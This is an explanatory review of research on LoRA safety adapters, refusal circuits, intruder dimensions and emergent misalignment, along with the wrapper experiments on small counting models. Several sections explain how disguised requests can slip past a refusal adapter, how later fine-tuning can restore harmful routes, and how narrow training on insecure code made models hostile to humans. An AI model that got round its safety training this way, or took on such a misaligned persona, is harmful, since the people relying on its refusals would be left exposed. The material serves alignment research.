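# Safety fine-tuning with adapters and the circuits already in the base model

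## Adapters, circuits and what it would mean for safety to survive

A safety adapter is a small set of extra weights that developers add to a language model and train until the model refuses harmful requests. The model's original weights stay frozen during this training, so whatever computation would have produced a harmful answer before may still exist afterwards. The research covered here is about the conditions under which that computation can still determine what the model writes.

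*SafeEvo* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trained an adapter on harmful requests paired with refusals. The base model was Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion weights that had until then been trained only to continue text. A second model judged the answers. On HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, the model complied with 50.3 percent before the training and 17.0 percent after it. On 200 harmful requests from another test, XSTest, whose wording imitates that of harmless questions, compliance fell only from 64.5 to 50.5 percent. The two test sets differ in more than their wording, so the gap does not establish a cause. The adapter may not have responded to the disguised requests, or it may have responded but something already in the base model overrode it. Researchers look inside the model because they cannot distinguish these cases from refusal rates alone.

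### Training a model to refuse

A base model is a language model that has been pretrained on a large body of text but not yet trained to be a safe assistant. An aligned model is a base model that developers have trained further to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests. Safety fine-tuning is the part of this further training meant to teach refusal. *Training-Free Refusal of MCP Exploits via Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) calls it a ubiquitous step in deploying frontier models. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) lists several common methods, including supervised training on example answers and training on human preferences.

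Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model on pairs of a request and the answer it should give. Training adjusts the weights to raise the probability of each successive token (a word or word fragment) of that answer. In safety fine-tuning, the answer paired with a harmful request is a refusal.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses a request x with two answers, a safe one y⁺ and a harmful one y⁻. It minimises the following quantity, averaged over the training pairs:

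L = −log σ( τ [ log( π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x) ) − log( π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x) ) ] )

Here π is the probability that the model in training gives an answer, π₀ is the probability under a frozen copy from before training, σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and τ is a constant that controls how far the model may drift from the copy. The loss falls when the safe answer gains more probability, relative to the frozen copy, than the harmful answer does. SFT on refusals does not explicitly penalize the harmful answer.

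Both methods score only the model's output text. A network that has lost the ability to compose the harmful answer can reach the same loss as one that still has the ability but suppresses it, so the training signal does not favour the first.

### The network and the adapter

Current language models are transformers, which represent each token of their input as a long list of numbers and update the list layer by layer. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this list the residual stream. Each layer reads from the stream, computes something, and adds the result back. Attention layers contain several heads that work in parallel, and each head moves information from one token's stream to another's. MLP layers (multi-layer perceptrons) work on one token at a time and contain thousands of neurons. After the last layer, the model turns the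 stream into a score for every possible next token.

The residual stream at any point is the sum of the starting representation and everything that earlier layers have added. Elhage and colleagues point out that information persists there unless a later layer deletes it. So an adapter trained for safety can add a push towards refusal while the information needed for a harmful answer stays in the stream.

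Heads and MLP layers do much of their work by multiplying an input by a matrix of weights. Full fine-tuning may change every entry of every matrix. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed to leave the matrices alone and to train a correction of restricted form:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

The pretrained matrix W₀ has d rows and k columns and stays frozen. Training changes only B, which has d rows and r columns, and A, which has r rows and k columns. The rank r is far smaller than d or k and limits the correction to r directions of input and r of output. The constant α sets the correction's strength. For an input x, the layer outputs W₀x + (α/r)BAx, the sum of the original output and the correction. A starts with random values and B with zeros, so the correction is zero at first and training begins from exactly the base model.

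The saving is large. A square matrix with 4,096 rows and columns holds about 16.8 million weights, whereas a rank-16 correction to it holds about 131,000, or less than 1 percent as many. (Hu and colleagues kept the word "adapter" for an older design that inserts additional layers. Later authors speak of LoRA adapters, and the broader usage is now normal.)

After training, a developer can keep A and B in a separate file or add their product to W₀ once and store the sum. Anyone who has A and B can subtract the product again and recover the base model. This follows from the arithmetic alone, so it is little evidence about what the model computes while the adapter is in place. An adapter in layer 10 alters the stream, so the untouched matrices of layer 11 receive different inputs and may compute something quite different from before. Freezing the weights makes it possible for an old computation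 to survive but does not guarantee it.

Several research groups train refusal this way. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026), a study of AI agents that use tools, trained rank-16 adapters on 80 harmful requests with short refusals and 80 harmless instructions with ordinary answers, then merged the adapters into the weights before testing. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) used rank 32 on Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, to strengthen refusal of harmful political requests. *Compliance2LoRA* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) trained a second network to generate an adapter for whichever safety policies apply to a given user. If a provider can switch each of n policies on or off, training a separate model for every combination would require 2ⁿ models. The provider can instead use one frozen reasoning model and the generator, which makes adapters on demand.

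Apart from their lower cost, adapters are attractive because they may preserve more of a model's reasoning. Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, started from the observation that full safety fine-tuning often damages reasoning, and conjectured that a low-rank update would disturb less of what the model already does. But this also raises a safety concern, because an update that leaves the circuits for mathematics intact may also leave intact the circuits for harmful answers.

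### Circuits and the tools for finding them

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, introduced the term "circuit" in work on image-recognition networks. They defined it as a computational subgraph, meaning a set of features and the weighted connections between them. In one of their examples, the network builds a car detector from wheel and window detectors. In a language model, a circuit is a small group of attention heads, neurons and connections that carries out one behaviour.

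One well-studied circuit is in GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) traced this behavior to three main groups of attention heads. One group detects that "John" has occurred twice, another steers attention away from the repeated name, and the "name mover" heads copy the remaining name to the output. Even when a circuit is present, it may not determine the answer every time. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) measured the model's accuracy on such sentences at 79.7 percent.

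A refusal circuit is the part of a model that produces refusals, but researchers use different criteria to identify it. Yu and colleagues require that the selected components express refusal in isolation, and they search only among MLP neurons. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) use the term for the attention heads and MLP layers that implement refusal. They rank these components by causal effect and don't require them to produce refusals on their own. Two papers can therefore report different refusal circuits in similar models without contradicting each other.

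Ablation means switching off a component to see which behaviour depends on it. The experimenter replaces the component's output with zero, or with its average over many inputs, and runs the model again. The main trap is that a small effect may mean either that the component was unimportant or that other components took over its job. In the "Mary" circuit, when the experimenters knocked out the name mover heads, other heads that do not normally copy the name began to do so. A large effect needs a control too, because removing any large enough part of a network does damage. Yu and colleagues compare each ablation with removing the same number of randomly chosen neurons.

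Activation patching copies internal activity from one run of a model into another. *PatchLens* (2026) illustrates it with two prompts, one about the Eiffel Tower, which the model places in Paris, and one about the Colosseum, which it places in Rome. The experimenter records the activity on both prompts, then runs the Colosseum prompt again with the activity at one layer and one token replaced by that from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer shifts towards "Paris", the copied activity was enough to cause the shift. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains that copying activity from a run that shows a behaviour into one that lacks it tests whether the activity is sufficient for the behaviour, while copying in the other direction tests whether it is necessary.

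For refusal, Nguyen and colleagues run a harmful request, substitute one layer's activity from a harmless request, and compute

effect = (s_patched − s_harmful) / (s_harmless − s_harmful)

where s is the model's score for the likeliest refusing token minus its score for the likeliest complying token. A value of 1 means that the substitution makes the model respond as it does to the harmless request, and 0 means that it changes nothing.

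A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activity, an idea that goes back to *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). Suppose an experimenter records the activations at one layer for a few hundred harmful and a few hundred harmless requests, then fits a weighted sum of them that separates the two groups. If the sum also sorts new requests correctly, the layer holds information about harmfulness. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) stresses that this does not show that the model uses that information when it produces a response. For example, a probe could succeed on a model that answers every harmful request.

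### How an older circuit could defeat the adapter

Safety training survives, as the term is used here, if the model keeps refusing when a request takes a form that wasn't in the training data, when other pressures favour answering, and when someone trains the model further. Each condition can fail through a different mechanism.

The input may not trigger the adapter. The correction BAx depends on x, the activity that reaches the layer, and training fits A and B to a limited set of harmful requests. An unusual wording or format may produce an x for which Ax is close to zero, and the layer then outputs nearly W₀x, as it would in the base model. *Jailbroken* (2023) calls the general problem mismatched generalization, meaning that a model's abilities extend to kinds of input that its safety training didn't cover.

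If a missing trigger explains the failures, they should cluster on inputs unlike the training examples. On those inputs, the adapter's output should be weak or resemble its output on harmless requests. Patching in the adapter's output from a plainly worded version of the same request should restore the refusal. Training on more kinds of requests should also help, at least for the kinds included.

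Alternatively, the adapter may respond, but a route from the base model may outweigh it. All layers add to the same residual stream, and the next token depends on the total. The same paper attributes many failures of aligned models to competing objectives, in which a prompt creates a conflict between the model's training to follow instructions and its training to be safe. A base model with only a refusal adapter has not been separately trained to follow instructions, but it has already learned from pretraining that answers tend to follow questions.

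On this account, the adapter's output should be about as strong on the requests that get through as on those the model refuses. Ablating the older components that push towards an answer should restore refusal. Raising α should also restore it, but this test needs harmless requests as a control, because a strong enough push towards refusal might make the model refuse everything. More training examples with the unusual wording would help only by strengthening the adapter's push towards refusal, since the adapter already detects the request.

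Later training may also restore the old route. Developers often fine-tune a safe model again for another purpose, and Xue and Mirzasoleiman note that this often degrades safety, under both LoRA and full fine-tuning. Degradation alone does not show that an old circuit has come back, because the later training could have built a new one. If the old route has been restored, harmful compliance should return after far less training than a comparable model without the original skill would need to acquire it, and the components that carry the answer should be the ones that carried it in the base model. Testing this requires that comparison model and a record of the base model's circuit from before the adapter was added.

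### The possibility that the adapter strengthens existing refusal

Base models already refuse some harmful requests, and an adapter might work mainly by amplifying the circuits responsible for those refusals. The three accounts above instead treat refusal as something new that training adds on top of an older, less safe system.

Research outside safety supports the idea. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) studied how Llama-7B keeps track of which object is in which box. They found a circuit of 72 attention heads that, with all other heads ablated, matched the whole model's accuracy of 66 percent. They then tested two versions of the model trained on arithmetic, one with LoRA and one with full fine-tuning. Both reached 82 percent on the box task. The original 72 heads, acting alone in these new models, reached 73 percent in the LoRA version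 and 72 percent in the other. The original circuit could therefore account for most, but not all, of the accuracy after either kind of training. A fresh search in the two arithmetic models found larger circuits of 175 heads that roughly contained the original one.

Prakash and colleagues also patched activity from a fine-tuned model into the base model, which improved the base model's performance. The two networks were evidently similar enough inside for activity from one to work in the other. The base model could already track boxes, and training improved that skill without having to suppress an opposing behaviour. Refusal has to displace an answer, so the result shows that LoRA can strengthen an existing skill, but not that this happens in safety training.

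For a safety adapter, the strengthening hypothesis predicts that a refusal circuit located before training will account for most refusals afterwards, and that ablating it in the adapted model will remove them. Patching the circuit's activity from the adapted model into the base model should make the base model refuse more often. The hypothesis also suggests restricting training to the circuit. Yu and colleagues do this by multiplying the LoRA correction by a mask that is zero everywhere except at the neurons of the base model's refusal circuit. If the hypothesis is right, this should work about as well as training without the mask, and better than training with a mask that keeps the same number of random neurons.

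All three kinds of failure remain possible when an adapter strengthens an existing refusal circuit. The amplified circuit may still miss an unusual request, and the route to a harmful answer may remain intact. But which requests are likely to cause failures would depend on how the adapter works. An adapter that mostly amplifies should fail on the kinds of request that the base model's refusal circuit doesn't recognise, whereas an adapter that builds a new detector should fail on requests unlike its training data, regardless of how the base model handled them.

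## What a low-rank update can change in a frozen network

An adapted layer outputs W₀x + (α/r)BAx. If Ax is zero, the second term is zero whatever B contains, so the layer outputs what the base model's layer would for the same x.

Many inputs satisfy this condition, because each row of A imposes only one equation on x. With 4,096 inputs and rank 16, that gives 16 equations in 4,096 unknowns, so the solutions form a space of at least 4,080 dimensions, called the null space of A. The part of x in the null space passes through W₀ alone, and the adapter responds only to the part in the remaining dimensions, of which there are at most 16.

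This is exact only for a single layer, because adapters in earlier layers change the x that later layers receive. Attention also spreads these changes from one token to others. For the whole network to compute what the base model computes, Ax must be zero at every adapted matrix and every token. Llama-3-8B has 32 layers with seven large matrices in each, so if all of them had adapters, Ax would have to be zero at 224 matrices for every token.

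Real activity rarely lies wholly in the null space either. A vector in a random direction has, on average, 16/4,096 of its squared length, or about 0.4 percent, in the adapter's 16 dimensions. Training raises that share for the inputs it covers. In *Label-Free Cross-Task LoRA Merging with Null-Space Compression*, Lee, Jeong and Yoon (2026) measured the fraction of an input's length that falls in the null space, using image models with 768 dimensions and rank-16 adapters. The fraction fell steadily during training in both image classification and depth estimation. After training, the models were more accurate on test images with a lower fraction. This is a correlation in vision models, and a large B can turn a small Ax into a large correction. Still, it suggests that adapters learn to pick up the activity typical of their training data, which is a reason to expect weaker responses to unusual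 inputs.

Suppose that A is fixed and one training step of size η updates B on an input x. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output, the step changes B by −ηg(Ax)ᵀ, leaving out the constant α/r. The layer's output for x then changes by −η‖Ax‖²g, as *Task-Driven Subspace Decomposition for Knowledge Sharing and Isolation in LoRA-based Continual Learning* (2026) proves. The output for a different input x′ changes by −η(Ax · Ax′)g. A training step on one harmful request therefore affects another only to the extent that A maps the two to similar vectors. If a disguised request produces an Ax′ at right angles to that of every training request, training B has no effect on it at that layer. In practice, A also changes during training and may come to map the two requests closer together.

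*Put the Space of LoRA Initialization to the Extreme* (2025) describes a method that records a model's activations on pretraining data and starts the adapter in their approximate null space, the directions they hardly use. This is meant to preserve what the model knows, but in a safety adapter it could also preserve the knowledge and skills that go into a harmful answer.

### A worked example with two numbers

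A toy layer shows how an adapter can produce refusals while the old route to an answer stays in place. Let the input be (h, t), where h is a signal of harmfulness and t is the strength of the topic, meaning how clearly the model has recognised what the request is about. The base layer computes two scores:

comply = 2t

refuse = 0.5h

The model does whichever has the higher score. It answers a plainly harmful request, (1, 1), because 2 is more than 0.5.

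One rank-one adapter adds 3h to the refusal score. Matrix A extracts h from the input, and B adds three times that number to "refuse". The model now refuses (1, 1), because the refusal score is 3.5 and the comply score is 2. If a disguised version of the request yields a harmfulness signal of only 0.2, the refusal score is 0.7, the comply score is still 2, and the model answers. The adapter never changes the comply score. For a harmless request, (0, 1), the input lies in the null space of A, so the refusal score doesn't change either.

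In a different rank-one adapter, A reads t and B subtracts 2t from the comply score. The comply score is now zero for every request, so the model refuses both harmful versions. But harmless requests used the same route, so the model can no longer answer them either.

| Request | Base model (comply / refuse) | Adapter adding 3h to refuse | Adapter subtracting 2t from comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plainly harmful (1, 1) | 2 / 0.5: answers | 2 / 3.5: refuses | 0 / 0.5: refuses |
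| Disguised harmful (0.2, 1) | 2 / 0.1: answers | 2 / 0.7: answers | 0 / 0.1: refuses |
| Harmless (0, 1) | 2 / 0: answers | 2 / 0: answers | 0 / 0: nothing favours an answer |

To make the model refuse the disguised request, the adapter would have to add more than 9.5h instead of 3h, but the model might then refuse harmless requests too. If the adapter adds 10h, the model refuses any request at full topic strength whose harmfulness signal exceeds about 0.19. A question about how to kill a frozen computer program might well exceed that, because of the word "kill".

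### Low rank does not prevent deletion

The adapter that cancels the comply score has rank one, so low rank does not prevent an adapter from removing an old route. The same holds for full-sized matrices. Let u be a unit vector in the output space of W₀. Subtracting u(uᵀW₀) from W₀ removes that direction from all of the matrix's outputs, and this correction also has rank one, with B = −u and A = uᵀW₀. Removing a direction from the whole residual stream takes one such correction for each matrix that writes to the stream.

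Low-rank corrections in many layers can also combine into a correction of higher rank. *The Expressive Power of Low-Rank Adaptation* (Zeng and Lee, 2023) begins with networks whose layers only multiply by matrices. With two layers, the adapted network computes (W₂ + Δ₂)(W₁ + Δ₁), which differs from the original product by W₂Δ₁ + Δ₂(W₁ + Δ₁). If each correction has rank R, each term has rank at most R, so the total has rank at most 2R. With L layers the limit is RL. Zeng and Lee proved that, under a mild condition on the matrices, well-chosen adapters match the best possible correction within that limit. In such a network, rank-16 adapters in each of 32 layers can produce an overall correction of rank up to 512.

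Adapters with a rank of half the embedding size can provably turn almost any transformer into any other of the same size. In a model with 4,096 embedding dimensions, that would be rank 2,048, far above what safety adapters use. The proof shows only that suitable adapters exist, so training may not find them.

Training on refusals does little to favor an adapter that deletes the existing route from topic to answer. In the toy layer, suppose that the probability of refusal depends on the refuse score minus the comply score, and that the layer can change freely. A training step on the harmful request (1, 1) increases the weights from h and t to "refuse" and decreases their weights to "comply". If the training data also contain harmless requests with ordinary answers, a step on (0, 1) pushes the two t weights back and leaves the two h weights unchanged, so the lasting change is mostly in how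 the layer responds to h. The harmless examples therefore protect both harmless answers and the route from topic to answer, which the harmful request also uses.

The training signal also weakens once the model refuses. With the usual loss, the gradient is proportional to the probability the model still assigns to complying. When the refuse score exceeds the comply score by 6, that probability is about 0.25 percent, so further training barely changes the weights, even though the comply score may still be 2.

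Sharing protects the harmful route only to the extent that harmless requests use it too. Suppose the toy layer received harmful topics and harmless topics as separate numbers, t₁ and t₂, with comply = 2t₁ + 2t₂. A rank-one adapter could then subtract 2t₁ and delete only the harmful route. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports evidence that real models have some separation of this kind. Removing a selected subset of weights sharply reduced harmful generation and left most other abilities in place. As a control, the researchers removed weights important for factual knowledge. Harmful generation then declined roughly in step with factual accuracy, so harmful answers draw on general knowledge, even if they depend on separate weights too.

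*Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) compared the main directions of weight updates from helpful and harmful training and found strong overlap. Filtering out the safety-related directions suppressed learning in general. This result is less encouraging than the previous one, but both can be true, since a scattered set of individual weights need not coincide with the main directions of an update. Selective deletion therefore remains possible, but an ordinary low-rank update is unlikely to achieve it by accident.

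### What training does to existing circuits

Experiments on harmless skills can show how real circuits respond to adapters. In the box-tracking study described earlier, the model reads a list of objects and boxes and answers a question about one box. Prakash and colleagues found that attention heads in the circuit locate where the right object appears in the text and pass that position along. The last group of heads then uses the position to fetch the object. Each group of heads had the same role before and after fine-tuning. The researchers attributed the improvement from fine-tuning mainly to better information about position.

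The original heads alone did about as well after full fine-tuning as after LoRA, while random sets of the same number of heads had accuracies of about 1 percent or less. Freezing the weights therefore had little to do with the old circuit's survival in this case.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) objected in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* that such studies choose tasks the base model already does well. They used LoRA to train Pythia-1.4B, a small open model, on five kinds of mathematical problem that it mostly failed. With rank 16, accuracy rose from 18.3 to 78.4 percent on addition and subtraction with numbers up to 300, and from 15.7 to 83.4 percent on number sequences.

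Wang and colleagues estimated how much each connection between components affected the output at successive points during training, and took the top 5 percent as the circuit. Most of the circuit's components (its nodes) stayed the same, but its connections (its edges) changed two to three times as fast as the nodes, relative to their number. Most of the added and deleted connections were in the middle layers. The researchers concluded that training had rewired existing components into new circuits, whereas Prakash and colleagues had found mainly additions to an existing circuit. The toy adapter that adds 3h makes the same kind of change as in Wang and colleagues' study, since it strengthens the connection from h to "refuse" without creating a new component.

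Part of the gap between nodes and edges may come from how circuits are measured. A node normally counts as part of a circuit as long as one of its edges does, whereas an edge drops out as soon as its score falls below the cutoff. Some edges can therefore enter or leave the circuit while the computation hardly changes. Full fine-tuning produced much the same pattern as LoRA, so this study too gives little reason to treat adapters as a special case.

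Wang and colleagues then tested whether the circuits could guide training. Their method finds the five layers whose connections changed most during fine-tuning and gives them adapters of higher rank. Across the tasks, accuracy was on average 2.46 percent higher than with standard LoRA of similar size. On addition and subtraction up to 300, using rank 32 in the five chosen layers and rank 8 elsewhere gave 82.7 percent accuracy, compared with 77.5 percent when the five layers were chosen at random. Because the method needs the circuits from both before and after fine-tuning, the model has to be trained once to find the layers and then again with the higher ranks.

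Learning arithmetic, like learning box tracking, does not conflict with an older skill that the model must keep for other requests. The circuit studies show that adapters can reuse and rewire existing components, but it is a conjecture that refusal adapters do the same.

### Intruder dimensions

Although LoRA and full fine-tuning looked alike in these circuit studies, they often leave different marks on the weight matrices themselves. Singular value decomposition breaks a matrix down into pairs of input and output directions, called singular vectors, each with a number for how strongly the matrix amplifies it. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, compared these directions before and after training. They called a singular vector y of the trained matrix an intruder dimension if

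max over i of cos(y, xᵢ) < ε

where the xᵢ are the singular vectors of the pretrained matrix and ε is a chosen threshold. A cosine of 1 means that two vectors point the same way, and 0 means that they are at right angles. An intruder is thus a direction that resembles none of the old ones. The main tests looked for intruders among the ten strongest directions of each matrix.

The experiments used RoBERTa-base, a small language model from 2019, fine-tuned on six classification tasks, and LLaMA2-7B, fine-tuned on code or mathematics. LoRA produced intruders in LLaMA2-7B at ranks up to at least 256, and consistently in RoBERTa at ranks up to 16. Full fine-tuning almost never produced any, and neither did LoRA at rank 2,048 on mathematics. When the scaling constant α was fixed at 8 instead of twice the rank, LoRA produced intruders even at very high ranks.

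Models trained with LoRA generally forgot less than fully fine-tuned models, even when both learned the new task equally well. Among RoBERTa models trained with LoRA, however, those with more intruder dimensions forgot more, and those trained at high learning rates forgot more than the fully fine-tuned model. To test whether these dimensions cause forgetting, Shuttleworth and colleagues weakened the strongest one in each matrix. In one LLaMA2-7B model trained on mathematics at rank 256, reducing them to 30 percent of their strength reduced forgetting by a third and lowered test accuracy by 0.1 percent. Weakening pretrained directions of similar strength instead increased forgetting.

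Later work has narrowed the contrast between the two methods. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *The Intruder Threshold*, derived the strength at which an update should create an intruder in a given layer:

s* = θ̄ / (γσ₁(BA))

Here σ₁(BA) is the strength of the adapter's strongest direction, γ is the LoRA scaling (usually α/r), and θ̄ is a threshold computed from the pretrained matrix alone. If s* is below 1, the adapter should already have produced an intruder at its trained strength. Across 9,840 layer scans, the formula came within a factor of two of the measured value 82 percent of the time, but assigning every layer the median measured value for its adapter did as well. The formula was more useful for telling layers apart. Given one layer with an intruder and one without, it ranked them correctly about 89 percent of the time.

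The share of layers with intruders varies greatly between models. With rank-256 adapters, Xie and Alanwar found intruders in 91 percent of layers in Mistral-7B, 8 to 17 percent in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and none in OLMo-2-7B. Halving the learning rate on Mistral reduced the share of layers past the threshold from 91 to 27 percent. Full fine-tuning stayed far below the threshold because it spread its update over about 385 directions in Qwen and 345 in Llama, so no single direction was strong enough. Intruders therefore result from concentrating a strong update in a few directions, which LoRA makes more likely but not inevitable.

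An adapter can disrupt a model's behavior even though the base weights stay frozen. When Xie and Alanwar strengthened the adapter in Mistral only in layers past the threshold, the model's perplexity on ordinary text, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, rose from 4.9 to 9,340. An update of equal total size in the other layers raised it to 39. But the damage was to general language ability, and neither group tested refusals or harmful answers, so it is unknown whether intruders weaken the route to a harmful answer more than the route to a harmless one.

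### Rank-one adapters and broad changes of behaviour

A very small update can change a model's behaviour far outside its training data. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on a narrow set of harmful examples begins to give malicious answers to unrelated questions. Betley and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 after fine-tuning models to write code with security flaws. The fine-tuning data contained only code, yet some of the models' answers to ordinary questions expressed hostility to humans.

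In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues produced emergent misalignment in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an aligned model, with rank-one adapters on only nine layers. Each adapter computes a single number per token and adds one fixed direction scaled by that number. Six adapters contributed to misalignment in general, and two specifically to misalignment in the domain of the training data. The researchers also extracted a misalignment direction from one model's activations. Ablating it reduced misaligned behaviour in models trained on other data and with higher-rank adapters, so different training runs had evidently converged on similar internal changes.

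A rank-one update can still be strong. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) uses a rank-one adapter with α = 256 and a rank-32 adapter with α = 64. Under the usual scaling of α/r, the product BA is multiplied by 256 in the first adapter and by 2 in the second. Differences between adapters of different ranks may therefore reflect this scaling as well as rank.

In *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?*, Cundy (2025) proposed that low rank itself favours such broad changes, a hypothesis that came out of a discussion at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation. On this view, a low-rank update has little capacity to build a specialised circuit for insecure code. It is simpler to amplify a malicious persona already in the model, which would write insecure code among other things. Misalignment should therefore peak at intermediate ranks, because very low ranks should teach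 the model little and very high ranks should allow the specialised circuit.

Cundy trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct three times at each of 18 ranks from 2 to 512. Average misalignment did peak near rank 50, while performance on the code task kept improving with rank. Cundy pointed out several weaknesses. Only about 2 percent of answers were misaligned, and two of the test questions accounted for most of the effect. Misalignment remained statistically significant at high ranks, where the hypothesis predicts little. Memory limits prevented the comparison with full fine-tuning.

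Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, compared rank-32 LoRA with full fine-tuning on the general-purpose Qwen2.5-32B. After training the instruction-tuned version on insecure code, they judged 3.4 percent of answers misaligned with LoRA and 0.3 percent with full fine-tuning. The base version showed the same contrast at lower rates. In a separate series of single runs, misalignment fell from 10.4 percent at rank 1 to 1.3 percent at rank 64. This supports the idea that more capacity permits a narrower solution, but misalignment peaked at the lowest rank instead of an intermediate one. At a lower learning rate the rank-1 adapter learned nothing, so the position of the peak may depend on the training settings. Higher ranks also fitted the training data better, so it is hard to separate the effect of rank from the effect of training progress.

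Two further results limit the hypothesis. When Drake and Eberstadt trained models on openly harmful medical advice, about 22 percent of answers were misaligned after full fine-tuning and about 25 percent after LoRA, so the unlimited rank of full fine-tuning did not prevent misalignment in this case. When trained on insecure code, models of 7 and 14 billion parameters had misalignment rates of about 2 percent or less at every rank tested.

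Another explanation, which does not depend on rank, is that training may favour a broad solution even when the adapter could learn a narrow one. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, found that a model can learn to misbehave only in the training domain if training adds a penalty based on KL divergence, a measure of how far two probability distributions differ. Without the penalty, the models learned general misalignment, which fitted the data and withstood perturbation better than the narrow solution.

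There is good evidence that the broad solution relies on something the model had before fine-tuning. Drake and Eberstadt could distinguish misaligned from aligned answers along a similar direction in the base model's activations. They also took the misalignment direction from one fine-tuned model and added it to the activations of another that shared only its pretraining. The second model gave misaligned answers 2.8 percent of the time, compared with 1.1 percent when they added a random direction. But when they steered the model away from the misalignment direction during full fine-tuning on the bad medical advice, misalignment rose from about 19 to 28 percent, so the training evidently produced the behaviour in another way.

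By analogy, a low-rank safety adapter might strengthen a general readiness to refuse more than it teaches the model about particular harms. The model would then be better at refusing harmful requests unlike the training examples, but would also tend to over-refuse. This is a conjecture, because none of these experiments trained a model to refuse. The effect of rank was also absent at 7 and 14 billion parameters, about the size of the models in most published experiments with safety adapters, which is another reason for caution.

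## A small model that kept its old skill under a new behaviour

The idea that fine-tuning covers an old skill instead of removing it draws heavily on an experiment with models that count letters. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023, published at ICLR 2024), Jain, Kirk and colleagues trained small transformers on one task, trained them again on another, and looked for what remained of the first. They concluded that fine-tuning usually leaves the existing skill intact and adds a "wrapper", a small, local change to how the network uses that skill.

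Fine-tuning in these experiments could change every weight in the model, not just those in an adapter, so the setup had no built-in protection for the old skill. None of the models had learned to refuse anything, but the researchers warned that a developer fine-tuning a model for an unrelated purpose might accidentally remove its safety wrapper. Later experiments tested that warning on real safety-tuned models.

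### The counting task

The main model had six layers and about 3 million weights. Jain and colleagues pretrained it on strings of the letters a, b and c generated by a formal grammar. Each prompt began with one token for the task and another for the letter. For example, the model might have to count how many times a occurred in the last 40 positions.

The researchers then fine-tuned the model for 10,000 steps to count only b. In some runs they planted a correlation in the training strings, so that each had exactly one more b than a. The model could then get every training example right by counting a, which it already knew how to do, and adding one. This shortcut gives wrong answers on strings without the correlation, so testing on them shows which method the model is using.

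The paper describes a fine-tuned skill as g(f(x)), where f is something the model could already compute and g is what fine-tuning adds. If g(f(x)) is correct on every input the new task allows, f is strongly relevant to the task. If it is correct on all the fine-tuning data, but only because of some peculiarity of that data, f is weakly relevant. Counting a is weakly relevant to counting b because every fine-tuning example has one more b than a, so g(n) = n + 1 gives the right answer. An existing ability to count b would be strongly relevant.

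The researchers varied relevance by changing how many of the pretraining questions concerned each letter. When 99.9 percent concerned a and 0.1 percent b, the pretrained model counted b correctly only 27 percent of the time. When 50 percent concerned a and 30 percent b, it counted b correctly 99.9 percent of the time.

A model with almost no practice on b learned to rely on the shortcut. After fine-tuning at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ on strings that all had the correlation, it was right on 100 percent of test strings with the correlation and 0 percent of those without it. More practice on b delayed this outcome but did not prevent it. With the larger share of b in pretraining, accuracy on strings without the correlation fell from 90 percent after 1,000 steps of the same fine-tuning to 20 percent after 10,000.

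The model with little practice on b had also lost its old skill, judging by its answers. Its accuracy at counting a fell from 100 to 17.5 percent on strings without the correlation.

### Looking for the old count

Jain and colleagues searched for the missing skill by pruning, which means setting neurons to zero. They picked the neurons whose removal should most reduce errors in counting a, and did no further training. In models with little practice on b, fine-tuned at the smaller learning rate of 10⁻⁶, pruning 5 to 15 neurons restored the ability to count a, while accuracy at counting b fell. Before pruning, a model of this kind that had learned the shortcut counted a correctly only 2.3 percent of the time. Zeroing so few neurons is unlikely to create a counting procedure, so the procedure was probably already there and pruning removed something that blocked it. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁵,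 pruning so few neurons did not have the same effect.

Linear probes could also read the count of a from the residual stream. In most runs they did about as well as on the pretrained model, and their accuracy dropped only when the model had little training on b and the learning rate was 10⁻⁵. The test strings lacked the correlation, so the probes could not have derived the count of a from the count of b. The paper defines a skill leniently, requiring only a correct linear readout at some layer, even if the model never uses it.

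Attention patterns are easier to interpret in a network whose program is known. The researchers therefore used Tracr, a tool that compiles a program directly into transformer weights, to build a three-layer model that counts a by attending to every a in the string. After fine-tuning to count b with the shortcut available, the model still attended to a. Attention also stayed on a without the shortcut at a low learning rate, but that model had not learned the new task and counted b correctly only 27 percent of the time. At a rate ten times higher, still without the shortcut, fine-tuning did change the computation. Accuracy on b reached 99 percent, and the model began to attend to b while still attending to a.

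### Bringing the skill back by retraining

The researchers then trained the fine-tuned models to count a again, a procedure they call reverse fine-tuning. Models with plenty of practice on b in pretraining performed well again after 100 to 1,000 steps, while those with little took about 3,000. A control model that was pretrained to count b and had never learned to count a reached perfect accuracy only after 4,500 steps, and only at the larger of the two learning rates.

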